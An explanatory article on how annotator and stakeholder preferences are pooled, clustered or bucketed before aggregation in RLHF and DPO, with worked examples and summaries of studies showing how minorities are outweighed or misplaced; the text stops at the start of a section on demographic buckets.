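# What is lost when annotator and stakeholder preferences are clustered before aggregation

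## Why are people grouped before their preferences are combined, and what happens to a minority if they are not?

Preference aggregation is the step in building an AI system that turns many people's judgments into one label, score, ranking or set of rules. Some of those judgments come from annotators, whom a developer pays or recruits to judge AI outputs, usually by choosing the better of two answers. Others come from stakeholders, people whom the system affects or who have been consulted about it, whether or not they label any data. Within both groups, people disagree about how long or blunt an answer should be, what counts as an insult, and which requests a chatbot should refuse, so whoever combines their judgments has to handle the disagreement somehow.

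The simplest method is pooling, which combines all the judgments at once without recording or using who gave them. Some developers and public-input projects sort people into groups first. Grouping can protect people who would be outweighed in a pooled average, but if the boundaries are in the wrong place, those people can be outweighed within their group instead. The loss depends on what grouping is compared with, usually pooling everyone or modelling each person separately, so a claim that grouping "erases" a minority means little without a stated comparison.

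### From choices to a reward model

The usual route from choices to a trained model runs through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Suppose a prompt x has two candidate answers, y₁ and y₂, and each answer has a hidden score, its reward r. The Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a person chooses y₁ as

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

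The probability depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change it. A difference of zero gives a probability of 0.5, about 2.2 gives 0.9, and about −2.2 gives 0.1.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers use the formula. They start with a language model they have already tuned on good example answers, collect choices between pairs of answers, and fit a reward model to those choices. The reward model is often a language model whose last layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number. They adjust it until the formula makes the observed choices as likely as possible. Then they use reinforcement learning to train the original language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. This procedure is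 called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model on the choices directly. It uses the same formula, so most of what follows applies to it as well.

The formula describes one person, or many people with the same tastes. Nothing in it has a place for who made the choice.

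### Three kinds of grouping, and the reasons for them

People who want to restore that information have three main ways to sort annotators or stakeholders. A learned cluster is a group that an algorithm forms from people with similar recorded judgments, such as the opinion groups on Polis, a platform where participants vote on one another's statements. A demographic bucket is a group defined in advance by a recorded attribute such as age, gender, race or country. The third way is to infer opposing camps from past ratings, as bridging algorithms do in order to favour items approved by people who usually disagree with one another.

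People are grouped mostly because each person has provided too little data to be modeled individually. Large preference datasets are often anonymous or hold too few comparisons per annotator. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) lists this first among the obstacles to learning from people with different tastes. For example, the public data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which millions of people judged whom a self-driving car should spare, hold only 13 comparisons per respondent. In *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making*, Chandak, Goel and Peters (2024) judged that too few for accurate individual models and fitted one model per country.

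Thirteen comparisons per annotator are far too few. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that choices between two answers can identify one person's preferences only if the number of suitably varied comparisons grows with the number of parameters in the reward model. According to Liu and colleagues, LLaMA 7B, a small language model, represents an answer internally as 4,096 numbers. A reward model that only weighted those numbers would need at least 4,096 comparisons from every annotator if it learned nothing from other people's choices. In practice it would need many more, because a single choice is a noisy measure of how likely the annotator is to prefer one answer to the other.

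People are also grouped to save training time and storage, since individual reward models require both. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use "user types" with similar rewards because learning person by person is impractical at scale. But grouping does not always reduce the computation needed. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey and Tamez (2026) point out that learning separately for every combination of K overlapping groups can create up to 2^K learning problems. Ten yes-or-no attributes would give 1,024 problems, each with only a small part of the data.

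The last reason to group people first is to protect minorities from the majority. This reason needs the most argument because pooling does not look like a majority vote. A developer fits a model to everyone's choices, including the minority's, without counting votes.

### What pooling hides

Take a population in which 80% of people choose answer A over answer B with probability 0.9, and the other 20% choose A with probability 0.1. Pool their choices, and the rate for A is

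0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74.

A population of identical people who each choose A with probability 0.74 gives the same overall figure as the split population. If every choice is anonymous, the two populations produce the same data, and collecting more of it only measures the 0.74 more precisely. A reward model fitted to either population scores A about 1.05 higher than B for everybody, which corresponds to a 0.74 probability of choosing A. In the split population, that probability is 16 percentage points too low for the majority and 64 points too high for the minority.

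Collecting more comparisons does not necessarily reveal the minority. Chidambaram and colleagues prove this for a population in which half the people have one set of preferences and the other half have the exact opposite. Since σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the pooled rate is 0.5 on every pair of answers, however strongly the two halves feel. Choices also cancel when the groups are unequal. If the 20% want the opposite of the 80% on everything, their choices cancel those of an equal number in the majority. The pooled rates then match, on every comparison, those of a population in which 60% have the majority's preferences and 40% have no preference and choose at random. (For A against B, the rate is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5, which is again 0.74.) So a developer who assumes the Bradley-Terry form and looks at many comparisons may be able to rule out a uniform population, but still be unable to tell an opposed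 minority from a large number of people with no preference.

*Position*, a 2026 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, generalizes the argument. When subgroups hold conflicting preferences, no sample of pooled two-way choices is large enough to determine both the subgroups' sizes and their preferences. Statisticians call this a failure of identifiability, because different combinations of sizes and preferences produce the same distribution of data. It is a worse problem than noise, which shrinks as data accumulate, and it is easy to miss because the pooled model still fits the aggregate choices well. In the paper's simulation, two subgroups held opposed preferences over five attributes, and the pooled model's weights were close to zero. Its mean squared error was 0.008 against the aggregate choices but 0.06 to 0.07 against each subgroup's choices, about eight times as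 large.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) shows that very different populations can produce the same pooled rate. If 74% of pooled choices favor A over B, there may be no lasting disagreement, with everyone wavering in the same way. Or 74% of people might always choose A and 26% always choose B. Or 48% might always choose A while 52% have no preference and pick at random because the interface requires a choice. These cases call for different responses (averaging the noise away, building separate models, or asking people a better question), but no test on anonymous two-way choices can reliably distinguish them.

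Asking some people the same question twice distinguishes the two populations with little extra annotation. In the uniform population, two answers disagree 38% of the time, whether they come from one person or two. In the split population, answers from different people also disagree 38% of the time, but two answers from the same person disagree only 18% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that this gap, here 20 percentage points, depends only on the persistent part of the disagreement. Letting people abstain similarly reveals who is indifferent. The proof assumes that, given a person's tastes, their second answer is independent of their first. Annotators who remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent would make an arbitrary choice look like a lasting preference, so the two questions should be spaced apart.

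Chidambaram and colleagues show that the spread of preferences can in principle be recovered without repeated choices from the same person, by having each person choose once among three answers. The result assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the answers vary enough, and that a person's type does not affect which answers they see.

Pooling also discards how strongly people feel. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can recover the ranking of answers by average reward from anonymous choices. Suppose 80% of people lean towards A and choose it with probability 0.7, while the other 20% find A offensive and choose it with probability 0.01. The pooled rate is 0.56, so A wins. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, however, the reward difference is about +0.85 for each member of the majority and −4.6 for each member of the minority. The average over everyone is −0.24, which favours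 B. In a uniform population with the same pooled rate, the average would favour A. Whether one person's 4.6 should outweigh several other people's 0.85 is a contestable moral question, since it treats rewards as comparable between people, and a developer who has only pooled data cannot pose it.

Shirali and colleagues show that pooled DPO ranks answers by Borda count, which is how often an answer beats a randomly drawn alternative. The ranking therefore depends on which alternatives were in the dataset, even with unlimited data. Across 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, changing the mix of alternatives could change the ranking of the options in 306, and the top choice in 136 of those. A minority's favourite answer can rise or fall solely because of what the developer compared it with. If labels are linked to the people who gave them, someone can choose the weighting deliberately.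 *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) proves that, with weights attached to individual people's labels, RLHF can recover any weighted average of their preferences.

The model is then trained against the reward model, and *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how stronger optimization concentrates its output on a few high-reward answers and further amplifies majority views. Under the formula for this final step, a model that starts out giving only the answers A and B, equally often, ends up giving them in the ratio e^(1.05/β) to 1. Here β is the weight on the penalty for drifting from the starting model. At β = 1 the trained model answers A 74% of the time, which matches the share of choices for A in the preference data. At β = 0.1 it answers B about once in 35,000 times.

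In two simulations, a single pooled model matched every group's preferences less often than separate models did. Chidambaram and colleagues simulated two exactly opposed personalities, each 30% of the population, and a third that made up the other 40%. The pooled model predicted the choices of the opposed pair 53% and 51% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and those of the third personality 67% of the time. Models trained separately, with the true personality known, reached 76%, 77% and 71%. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters who wanted concise, detailed or technical answers. Their pooled reward model agreed with one group 56% of the time and with the other two 41% and 40%. Separate reward models for three learned clusters raised the figures to 64%, 69% and 73%.

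Each group had twenty raters, so group size cannot explain which group the pooled model served, although Gopinadh and colleagues attribute the result to a majority dominating the training. Perhaps one group's preferences were easier to express in the features they used. The experiment is small, with 971 comparisons and about 15 raters in the test set. Still, it suggests that pooling can disadvantage a group that is not a minority.

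The evidence from real respondents is less direct but supports the same conclusion. Chandak and colleagues trained one combined model on Moral Machine answers, with an equal number from each country. They then chose cases on which the countries disagreed and compared the model's decisions with those of several voting rules in which each country's own model cast a vote. The combined model made the same decision as approval voting, which picks the option with the most supporters, in 84% of rounds. Despite the equal sampling, it behaved much like a majority vote and did not blend the countries' views in proportion.

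### Averaging people one at a time

Averaging people's preferences can serve a minority poorly even if the developer records who made each choice and has enough data to estimate every person's preferences.

In 2018, Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues proposed a scheme for the Moral Machine that represents each person's preferences as a vector of weights on features of the situation. The person prefers whichever option has the higher weighted score. They averaged the vectors across the population and used the average to decide every case. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines this scheme in a simple population, where everyone in the majority shares one vector and everyone in the minority shares another. When the two groups disagree, a minority that makes up 25% of the population gets its preferred outcome in fewer than 25% of cases, and the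 shortfall grows as the groups' preferences move further apart.

The geometry is easy to follow in two dimensions. Draw the two vectors as arrows of length one from the same point, with an angle φ between them, and let the difference between any two options point in every direction with equal chance. Two arrows then disagree on a share of cases equal to the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The averaged arrow lies somewhere between the two groups' arrows, at an angle γ from the majority's, so the minority wins a share γ/φ of the disputes. If the minority makes up a fraction α of the population,

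tan γ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ).

For α = 0.25 and φ = 90 degrees, tan γ is one third, γ is 18.4 degrees, and the minority wins 18.4/90, or 20.5%, of disputes. At 150 degrees γ shrinks to 13.2 degrees and the share falls to 8.8%. The same formula fills in other cases:

| Angle between the groups | Cases in dispute | Won by a 10% minority | Won by a 25% minority | Won by a 40% minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
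| 30° | 17% | 9.7% | 24.6% | 39.8% |
| 60° | 33% | 8.7% | 23.2% | 39.0% |
| 90° | 50% | 7.0% | 20.5% | 37.4% |
| 120° | 67% | 4.8% | 15.9% | 34.1% |
| 150° | 83% | 2.3% | 8.8% | 25.5% |
| 180° | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When the groups nearly agree, averaging their preferences lets the minority win a share of the disputes roughly proportional to its size. When they are far apart, most of the minority's preference vector cancels against the majority's. Only the direction of the sum matters, and that direction is almost the one the majority wanted. The minority therefore wins a smaller share of the disputes as their number grows.

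Tactical answers make the minority's position worse. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority can always report an exaggerated vector that pulls the average back onto its true preference. Whenever there is a stable outcome, in which nobody gains by changing their report, the majority wins every dispute. For a 25% minority, such an outcome exists at any angle below about 160 degrees. I would give this result less weight than the one for truthful answers, because it assumes that participants know the group sizes and the direction of the average, and that they can report a vector directly, whereas real annotators only compare pairs of options.

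Taking the coordinate-by-coordinate median instead of the mean does not help the minority, because the majority wins every dispute even if everyone is honest. Following the preferences of one person drawn at random gives a 25% minority 25% of the disputes on average. Economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance, but it is a useful benchmark for proportionality.

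### When groups become the unit

Grouping people before combining their preferences means counting group majorities instead of individuals, so the result can depend on where the group boundaries fall, even if everyone's preferences stay the same. Suppose 100 people are divided into five groups of 20, each group adopts the preference of its majority, and 20 of the 100 share an uncommon preference. If those 20 are spread evenly, there are four in each group and they win none. If they are all in one group, they win that group. Eleven would be enough to win it, and the other nine would make no difference to the result in any group.

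Whether grouping helps a minority depends on how the groups are then used. If the five groups vote, the minority's group loses four to one, and the minority is no better off than under pooling. If each group gets its own model, the minority gets what it asked for. MaxMin-RLHF applies a max-min rule to learned clusters, choosing the option whose worst-off group does best. Under this rule, one group may decide the outcome against the wishes of the other four.

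Two rounds of majority voting can even let the smaller side win. If nine people are split into three groups of three, four of them can outvote the other five by having two members in each of two groups. *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems* (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021) gives the example of 15 voters in three groups of five, where six can win. In general, with k people in each of l groups and both numbers odd, the smallest winning side has (k + 1)/2 × (l + 1)/2 members. For nine groups of nine, that is 25 of 81 people, or 31%, and the fraction falls towards a quarter as the groups grow larger and more numerous.

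Social choice theorists call this the referendum paradox, and *Probability calculations under the IAC hypothesis* (2012) puts its probability at one in eight for three equal districts, if every split of the vote within a district is equally likely. Learned clusters would not behave like these districts, because an algorithm forms them by grouping people who agree, but demographic groups might come closer.

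Böttcher and Kernell also give one argument against grouping voters and one for it. If every voter has the same better-than-even chance of choosing the right option, a direct vote is always more likely to be right than a two-stage vote, and the gap is widest when there are as many groups as there are people in each. But when turnout and competence vary together from group to group, the two-stage vote often represents the whole electorate better, because a group whose members seldom vote keeps its weight. Likewise, when one country supplies most of the labels in a preference dataset, pooling them gives that country most of the influence, which counting country by country avoids.

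### Four kinds of loss

A grouping can cost people their influence at several points, and each calls for a different repair.

People can be outvoted even inside a correctly sorted group. In each group of 20, 16 members outvoted the other four. The four may have lost nothing compared with pooling everyone's preferences, since they would have been outvoted there too. But they lost all the influence that a separate model for each person would have given them.

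A person can also end up in the wrong group. If there are two camps of equal size whose members take their own camp's side in 60% of comparisons, then after 13 comparisons per person, even a sorting method given both camps' exact rates would misplace 23% of people. Those people would get a model built for the other camp, and their choices would make that model less accurate for the people who belong there.

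Sometimes people who share a preference never get a group of their own. The analyst may have chosen too few clusters, or these people may be too few or too scattered for the algorithm to separate them. The analyst may also have grouped people by age and by gender but not by both together, so that young women, an intersectional group, are not grouped together. These people will be outvoted in whichever groups they are placed in, but fairer voting within those groups would not give them their own.

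Finally, a project can exclude people before it groups anyone. Chandak and colleagues modelled the 197 countries for which the Moral Machine data held more than 100 samples. The cut-off was sensible for fitting a model, but it left respondents from every other country without a model or a vote, in a study designed to represent smaller blocs fairly. Reweighting the 197 countries would not include these respondents. Including them would require more answers from their countries, or a model that also uses data from neighbouring ones.

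## How do algorithms cluster annotators by their choices, and whom do they misplace?

A clustering algorithm can sort annotators using only a record of which choices each person made. Most methods for preference data are versions of expectation-maximisation (EM), a procedure for fitting several models at once when the data don't show which model each observation belongs to. Here the models are reward models, and the missing information is each annotator's type.

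### Sort, refit, repeat

The developer picks the number of clusters, K, and starts with K different reward models. The algorithm then alternates two steps. In the first, it checks how well each reward model predicts each annotator's choices. If annotator i chose answer w over answer l in comparisons j = 1 to m, the fit of model k to that annotator is

L_ik = ∏_j σ(r_k(w_j) − r_k(l_j)),

which is the probability that model k gives to the whole run of choices. In the second step, the algorithm refits each reward model to the choices of the annotators assigned to it. The refitted models change some of the assignments, so it repeats both steps until they settle. They may settle on a poor grouping if the starting models were bad. Chidambaram and colleagues, whose version is called EM-DPO, list this among its limitations and start from a cruder clustering.

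The versions differ in what it means to assign someone. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, send each annotator wholly to the model that fits best, which is known as hard assignment. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, do the same, but first learn a shared representation of the answers from everybody's data, so that the clusters differ only in how they weight its features. EM-DPO uses soft assignment, which divides each annotator among the clusters in the proportions

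γ_ik = η_k L_ik / Σ_l η_l L_il,

where η_k is the current estimate of cluster k's share of the population. An annotator with proportions of 0.8 and 0.2 counts as four-fifths of a person when the algorithm refits one model and a fifth of a person when it refits the other. EM-DPO also skips the reward models and trains K copies of the language model directly on the choices.

A robotics method called PREC falls between the two. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, give each user full weight in the best-fitting cluster and a small "leak" weight in every other, because a cluster with only a few users can overfit their labels. The leak can dilute a small group's preferences. With 30 users, a cluster of three and a leak of 0.1 (a figure chosen for illustration), the three members contribute a weight of 3 and the other 27 users a weight of 2.7, so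 almost half the evidence behind the cluster's reward model comes from outsiders. Even so, the leak seems to have helped on balance. It raised the average satisfaction of the worst-off 30% of simulated users on all four simulated robots, from 0.364 to 0.481 on one and by 0.01 to 0.03 on the others.

### Who ends up in the wrong cluster

Suppose 80 of 100 annotators are of one type and 20 of another. The two types prefer opposite answers in every pair. Each annotator judges five pairs, choosing their type's preferred answer with probability 0.7. Assume, generously, that the algorithm is given the correct probabilities for both types and the correct 80/20 split.

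An annotator who takes the minority's side three times out of five fits the minority's model better, by 0.7/0.3, or 2.33 to 1. But majority members are four times as common, so the odds that this annotator belongs to the minority are only 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, and the algorithm puts them in the majority's cluster. It takes four or five minority-side choices to outweigh the prior, the assumed 80/20 split. A member of the minority makes that many with probability

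5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.528.

The algorithm puts 47% of the minority in the majority's cluster, but only 3% of the majority in the minority's. It is working properly, since no other rule would misplace fewer people in total (about 12 of the 100). It keeps the total low by making most of its errors on the smaller group.

More comparisons help quickly:

| Comparisons per person | Minority misplaced, with the prior | Majority misplaced, with the prior | Either type misplaced, without the prior |
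|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 47% | 3% | 16% |
| 13 | 17% | 2% | 6% |
| 25 | 4% | 0.6% | 2% |

The assignment step in MaxMin-RLHF has no prior, which helps small groups less than it appears to. With five comparisons, it would misplace only 16% of the minority, but it would also misplace 16% of the majority. Those 13 people would join a cluster with just 17 members of the minority. On new pairs of answers, people in that cluster would take the minority's side 52% of the time, so a reward model that predicted their choices correctly would score the two answers almost equally.

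The choices used to form the cluster would hide this problem. The algorithm selected people because they had made minority-side choices, so 71% of the cluster's recorded choices are on the minority's side. A model fitted to those choices would seem to perform reasonably well until someone tested it on new comparisons.

Soft assignment can correct a group's model without placing its members correctly. An annotator with three minority-side choices counts 37% towards the minority's model. Over a large sample these fractions average out, and the model reaches the correct 70%. But if each person must then be served by one model, the developer still has to place everyone in a group, and 47% of the minority get the wrong model.

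### One choice per person

When each annotator makes only one choice between two answers, the algorithm cannot look for patterns across a person's choices, and a population split evenly between two opposed preferences looks the same as an indifferent one. Chidambaram and colleagues therefore argue that two-way choices are not enough to identify the types of annotator, and propose that each person pick one answer out of three.

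It is easy to see why a third answer helps. Let one half of the population score three answers at 2, 0 and −2, and the other half score them at −2, 0 and 2. Any two of the answers split the population evenly. When people choose among all three, each half goes for its own favourite and hardly anyone picks the middle answer. Under the three-way version of the Bradley-Terry formula its share is

1 / (e² + 1 + e⁻²) = 0.12,

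whereas in an indifferent population it would be a third. The middle answer therefore gives the opposed halves away.

In the earlier simulation with three personalities, offering users a third answer helped only partly. When each user made one choice between two answers, EM-DPO correctly predicted the preferences of the two opposed personalities 52% and 55% of the time and those of the third 65% of the time. Its average accuracy was about the same as that of a single pooled model. With three answers to choose from, the figures were 58%, 58% and 63%, but accuracy for the opposed pair was still far below that of models trained on the true labels.

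The argument is also narrower than the paper's subtitle, *The Necessity of Ternary Preferences*, suggests, because the proof covers only one choice per person. When the data link several choices to the same annotator, two-way comparisons can also reveal types. In the example with five comparisons, two choices by one person match the same type's preferences 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), compared with 50% in an indifferent population. EM-DPO's other experiment used such linked data, with 32 two-way choices from each simulated user, and the algorithm formed useful clusters.

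### Recovering groups that someone planted

The best-known demonstration of clustering before aggregation is in *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024). In a first, small test, 80% of the preference data favoured film reviews with positive sentiment and 20% favoured short ones. GPT-2 trained on the pooled data wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min version wrote positive, short ones. Neither group had to give anything up, because the majority was nearly indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment.

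The larger test used groups that did conflict. Chakraborty and colleagues had GPT-4 play the annotators, giving it one-sentence instructions such as to favour answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, or answers that only a doctoral student in the field could. They built three such pairs of groups and trained Tulu2-7B, an open language model. They measured how often a single reward model agreed with each group, and how often GPT-4, judging by each group's instruction, preferred the trained model's answers to those of the untrained one. For the pupil and doctoral groups the results were:

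| Training | Reward model's accuracy, majority | Reward model's accuracy, minority | Win rate, majority | Win rate, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model, groups 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 56.0% | 52.0% |
| One reward model, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 57.8% | 44.0% |
| One reward model, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 54.8% | 48.0% |
| One reward model, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.1% | 45.1% |
| Two clusters and max-min rule | – | – | 57.5% | 60.0% |

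At 10:1, the single reward model predicted the minority's preferences less accurately than chance, and most of the decline in its accuracy for them had already occurred at 2:1. The paper's overall accuracy also fell, from 68.6% to 56.8%, but that figure counts the two groups equally. Weighted by their numbers in the training data, accuracy at 10:1 would be 68.9%, so a developer who tracked only the weighted figure would not have noticed the decline.

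In the other two pairs, clustering with the max-min rule gave the second group win rates of 56.0% and 55.6%, compared with 46.0% and 45.0% for the single reward model trained on the 10:1 mixture. These comparisons overstate the method's advantage, because the algorithm formed its clusters from an even mixture, with 30 annotators from each group. Compared with a single reward model trained on the same even mixture, it raised the second group's win rate by 8, 2 and 3 percentage points in the three pairs. The evaluation used 50 prompts, so chance alone could easily move a win rate by several points.

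After four rounds of EM, every annotator was in the right cluster, but the experiment had removed nearly everything that makes the task hard. The groups were equally large and wanted opposite things. All 30 members of a group were the same language model following the same sentence, and K was set to two because there were two groups. The algorithm never had to find three people among 33, as the 10:1 ratio would have required. EM also returns K clusters whatever data it is given. If preferences vary along a continuous range, as Chidambaram and colleagues think most likely, EM will cut the range into K pieces that may not match any real group.

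EM-DPO's test on opinion polls is a little closer to real people, because its simulated users' answers follow real national percentages for Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. Clustering raised accuracy for the British, the smallest group at 15% of users, from 68.1% to 71.0%, and for the Pakistanis from 75.4% to 76.7%. It lowered accuracy slightly for the Indonesians (73.2% to 71.5%) and the Mexicans (75.4% to 74.7%). However, each country's score comes from whichever model in the ensemble did best on that country's test data, so it measures whether a suitable model exists, not whether the algorithm would send a particular Briton to it. And because every simulated Briton draws each answer from the national percentages, the Britons differ from one another only by chance, and the data contain no distinct British minority that the method could misplace.

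### Protecting the worst-off cluster

Clustering helps a minority only if the next step uses the clusters well. MaxMin-RLHF trains one language model for everybody. At each training step, it finds the cluster with the lowest average reward and adjusts the model in that cluster's favour. This max-min rule is attractive for small groups because it ignores cluster size.

Comparing rewards between clusters is the weak point, because choices reveal only differences in reward, so each cluster's scores have an arbitrary zero. Suppose cluster 1 scores answer A at 2 and B at 0, while cluster 2 scores A at 0 and B at 1. If the final model answers A with probability p, the clusters' average rewards are 2p and 1 − p, and the max-min rule (ignoring the penalty for drifting from the starting model) makes them equal at p = 1/3. Adding 1 to both of cluster 2's scores changes no choice probabilities, but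 the rule then gives p = 2/3. Adding 2 makes the model answer A every time. The arbitrary zeros from fitting can therefore determine which cluster counts as worst off, unless the developer fixes them in a defensible way, such as setting each cluster's average reward under the starting model to zero.

EM-DPO avoids this by comparing regret, which is the reward a cluster would get from its own best model minus what it gets from the shared one. The arbitrary constant appears in both terms and cancels. In the example, the regrets are 2(1 − p) and p, which are equal at p = 2/3 whatever constants are added to the scores. The min-max regret rule, which minimises the largest regret of any cluster, reduced that regret from 3.18 under ordinary pooled DPO to 1.73 on the poll data, and from 4.14 to 3.44 on the personality data. EM-DPO inferred both the clusters and their best models, so these figures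 do not measure the regret of someone placed in the wrong cluster.

Rules that favour the worst off also reward exaggeration. Park and colleagues give an example in which annotators report how strongly they favour each answer, and the rule takes the lowest report for each answer and rescales the results to add up to one. One person favours answer A at 60%, and everyone else favours it at 20%. If everyone reports honestly, A gets 33%. If that one person claims 87% instead, A gets 60%, exactly what that person wanted, however many others disagree. Park and colleagues suggest charging annotators for the effect their reports have on other people, which would remove the incentive to lie but is hard to imagine in ordinary annotation work.

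### When a type gets no cluster

A rule that protects the worst-off cluster can fail to protect people who have no cluster of their own. For example, an algorithm might sort 100 annotators of three types into two clusters (K = 2). When the answers differ in length, 60 annotators choose the short one with probability 0.8, and the other 40 choose the long one with the same probability. When one answer contains a joke about illness, six of those 40 choose the answer without the joke with probability 0.9, while everyone else chooses the one with the joke with probability 0.7.

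If the two sorts of question are equally common, the best fit with two clusters puts the six with the 34 who share their taste for long answers. Giving the six a cluster of their own would force the 60 and the 34 together, and that would cost about four times as much in fit (measured by the log of the probability of the observed choices). In the merged cluster, the rate for the answer without the joke is

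(6 × 0.9 + 34 × 0.3) / 40 = 0.39.

Both clusters' reward models now score the joke higher, so the max-min rule has to compromise between the clusters on length but not on jokes. It protects the merged cluster of 40 but doesn't help the six on jokes, the one subject where they differ from everyone else. The six gain a little over pooling, where the rate would be 0.34, but not enough to change which answer wins. For that, they would need to make up more than a third of their cluster.

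One way around the problem is to describe each person as a mixture of shared prototypes instead of assigning them to one cluster. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) does this with K prototypes and weights that add up to one, so somebody can be 70% one prototype and 30% another. The developer only has to learn K weights for a new user, which takes little data. On summaries of Reddit posts, with one group that preferred long summaries and another that preferred short ones, PAL correctly predicted 92.8% of choices by people in the training data and 91.6% of choices by new people, after ten comparisons from each. A rival method that clustered users reached 91.1% for people in the training data but only 54.6% for new ones.

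However, a mixture can only combine what its prototypes contain. If the two prototypes represent the 60 and the 34, who all like the joke, every mixture will favor the joke too, and the six will still have no accurate model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL fails for new users whose tastes lie outside the range that mixtures of the prototypes can cover. They leave adding prototypes as such people appear to future work.

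### How many clusters, and clusters of what?

Much therefore depends on K, the number of clusters. With K = 1 the developer pools all annotators, and with K equal to the number of annotators each person gets their own model. Park and colleagues prove a bound on the total loss for values of K in between. One part of the bound grows with K because the same data must support more reward models. Another part shrinks because each person's cluster is closer to their own preferences. This second part is an average over annotators, so six badly served people in a hundred have little effect on it, and a K that minimises the bound can still be too small for them.

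Kim and colleagues compared clustering users with pooling them all and with modelling each one separately, using simulated robots and 30 scripted users who each labelled 50 or 100 short clips of movement as good or bad. Two, three or five clusters generally satisfied the users better than either one pooled policy or 30 individual ones, and the pattern mostly held when noise altered 16% or 28% of the labels. With so little data per person, modelling everyone separately was not a safe alternative to clustering. The measure for the worst-off users averages the bottom 30%, or nine people, so it could rise while two or three of them did worse.

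In their results, the best K also depends on the measure used. The silhouette score, which compares each user's distance from their own cluster with their distance from the next nearest, was highest for two clusters (0.64, against 0.61 for three and 0.54 for five). The Calinski-Harabasz index, which divides the spread between clusters by the spread within them, was highest for three (411, against 406 and 383). Three and five clusters did well most consistently on user satisfaction. Kim and colleagues leave the choice of K to whoever deploys the robots, partly for a reason unrelated to how many kinds of people there are, which is that a regulator may require separate validation of each policy.

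EM-DPO's developers had a similar experience when they tried several values of K on validation data containing every planted group. Accuracy showed no trend. The reward margin, which measures how decisively a model favours the chosen answer, peaked at four clusters or rose only slightly beyond that. They used four clusters in both experiments, although one had only three planted personalities. An extra cluster does little harm in a simulation, but with real annotators, nobody would know it was extra. Their validation set also contained plenty of data from each group, which a developer can't ensure for a minority that hasn't been identified.

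Clusters can also reflect how readily annotators say yes rather than what their tastes are. PREC's scripted users all call a clip good when it scores above 0.5 on their personal scale, but real people use different thresholds. Two annotators might rank a set of messages identically from least to most sexist, yet one flags the worst 10% and the other flags the worst 40%. With yes-or-no labels, an EM algorithm improves its fit by giving each of them a separate model, even though the models differ only by a constant added to every score. This uses up a cluster that a group with different views might have needed. Asking annotators which of two messages is worse avoids the problem, because the constant cancels when the two scores are compared.

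Careless annotators cause a similar problem in comparison data. Suppose 80 annotators choose the majority's answer with probability 0.9, 15 click at random, and five choose the majority's answer with probability 0.1. With two clusters, the five are grouped with the random clickers, because a model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 predicts their choices better than one that gives the majority's answer 0.9. Random clickers make up three-quarters of that cluster, so its reward model favours the five's answer by only 60 to 40. A developer who inspected the cluster might reasonably conclude that it held unreliable workers and delete it.

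### Tests on real annotators

Park and colleagues did use real people's choices. They took the five busiest workers from a dataset of human judgments on summaries of Reddit posts, with 5,373 training comparisons from each, and fitted two clusters. The clustered reward models predicted the workers' choices on separate validation data better than a single model did. The difference was statistically significant for LLaMA 3 8B, the larger of the two language models they tried, and so was the gain from giving each worker a separate model.

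So real annotators can differ in ways that clustering detects. But with thousands of comparisons per worker, there is little risk of misplacing anyone, and five people are too few to include a meaningful minority. The test also doesn't show what the clusters captured, which could be different values or different habits, such as preferring longer summaries.

Chen and colleagues found less to cluster in Pick-a-Pic, a collection of people's choices between AI-generated images, where PAL beat earlier reward models even with a single prototype. They attribute this to the way developers collect such data. Annotators often work to a strict rubric, supervisors monitor their performance, and a few people supply a disproportionate share of the labels. They point out that a rubric "crowdsources the criteria of the rubric" and not the annotators' own preferences. To test PAL on clear disagreement, they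 had to create it by adding red and blue filters to the images for two invented groups. The Reddit groups on which PAL did so well were also constructed, using a rule about summary length. If an annotator with an unusual view follows the rubric, that view does not appear in the data, so a good fit with K = 1 could mean either that annotators agree or that they were told what to prefer.

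## What do demographic buckets reveal, and what do they hide?

A clustering algorithm groups people based on a few noisy choices, so an unusual run of answers can put someone in the wrong group. Demographic buckets avoid this problem because they don't depend on those answers, but people in the same bucket may not want the same things.

### Quotas, weights and averages

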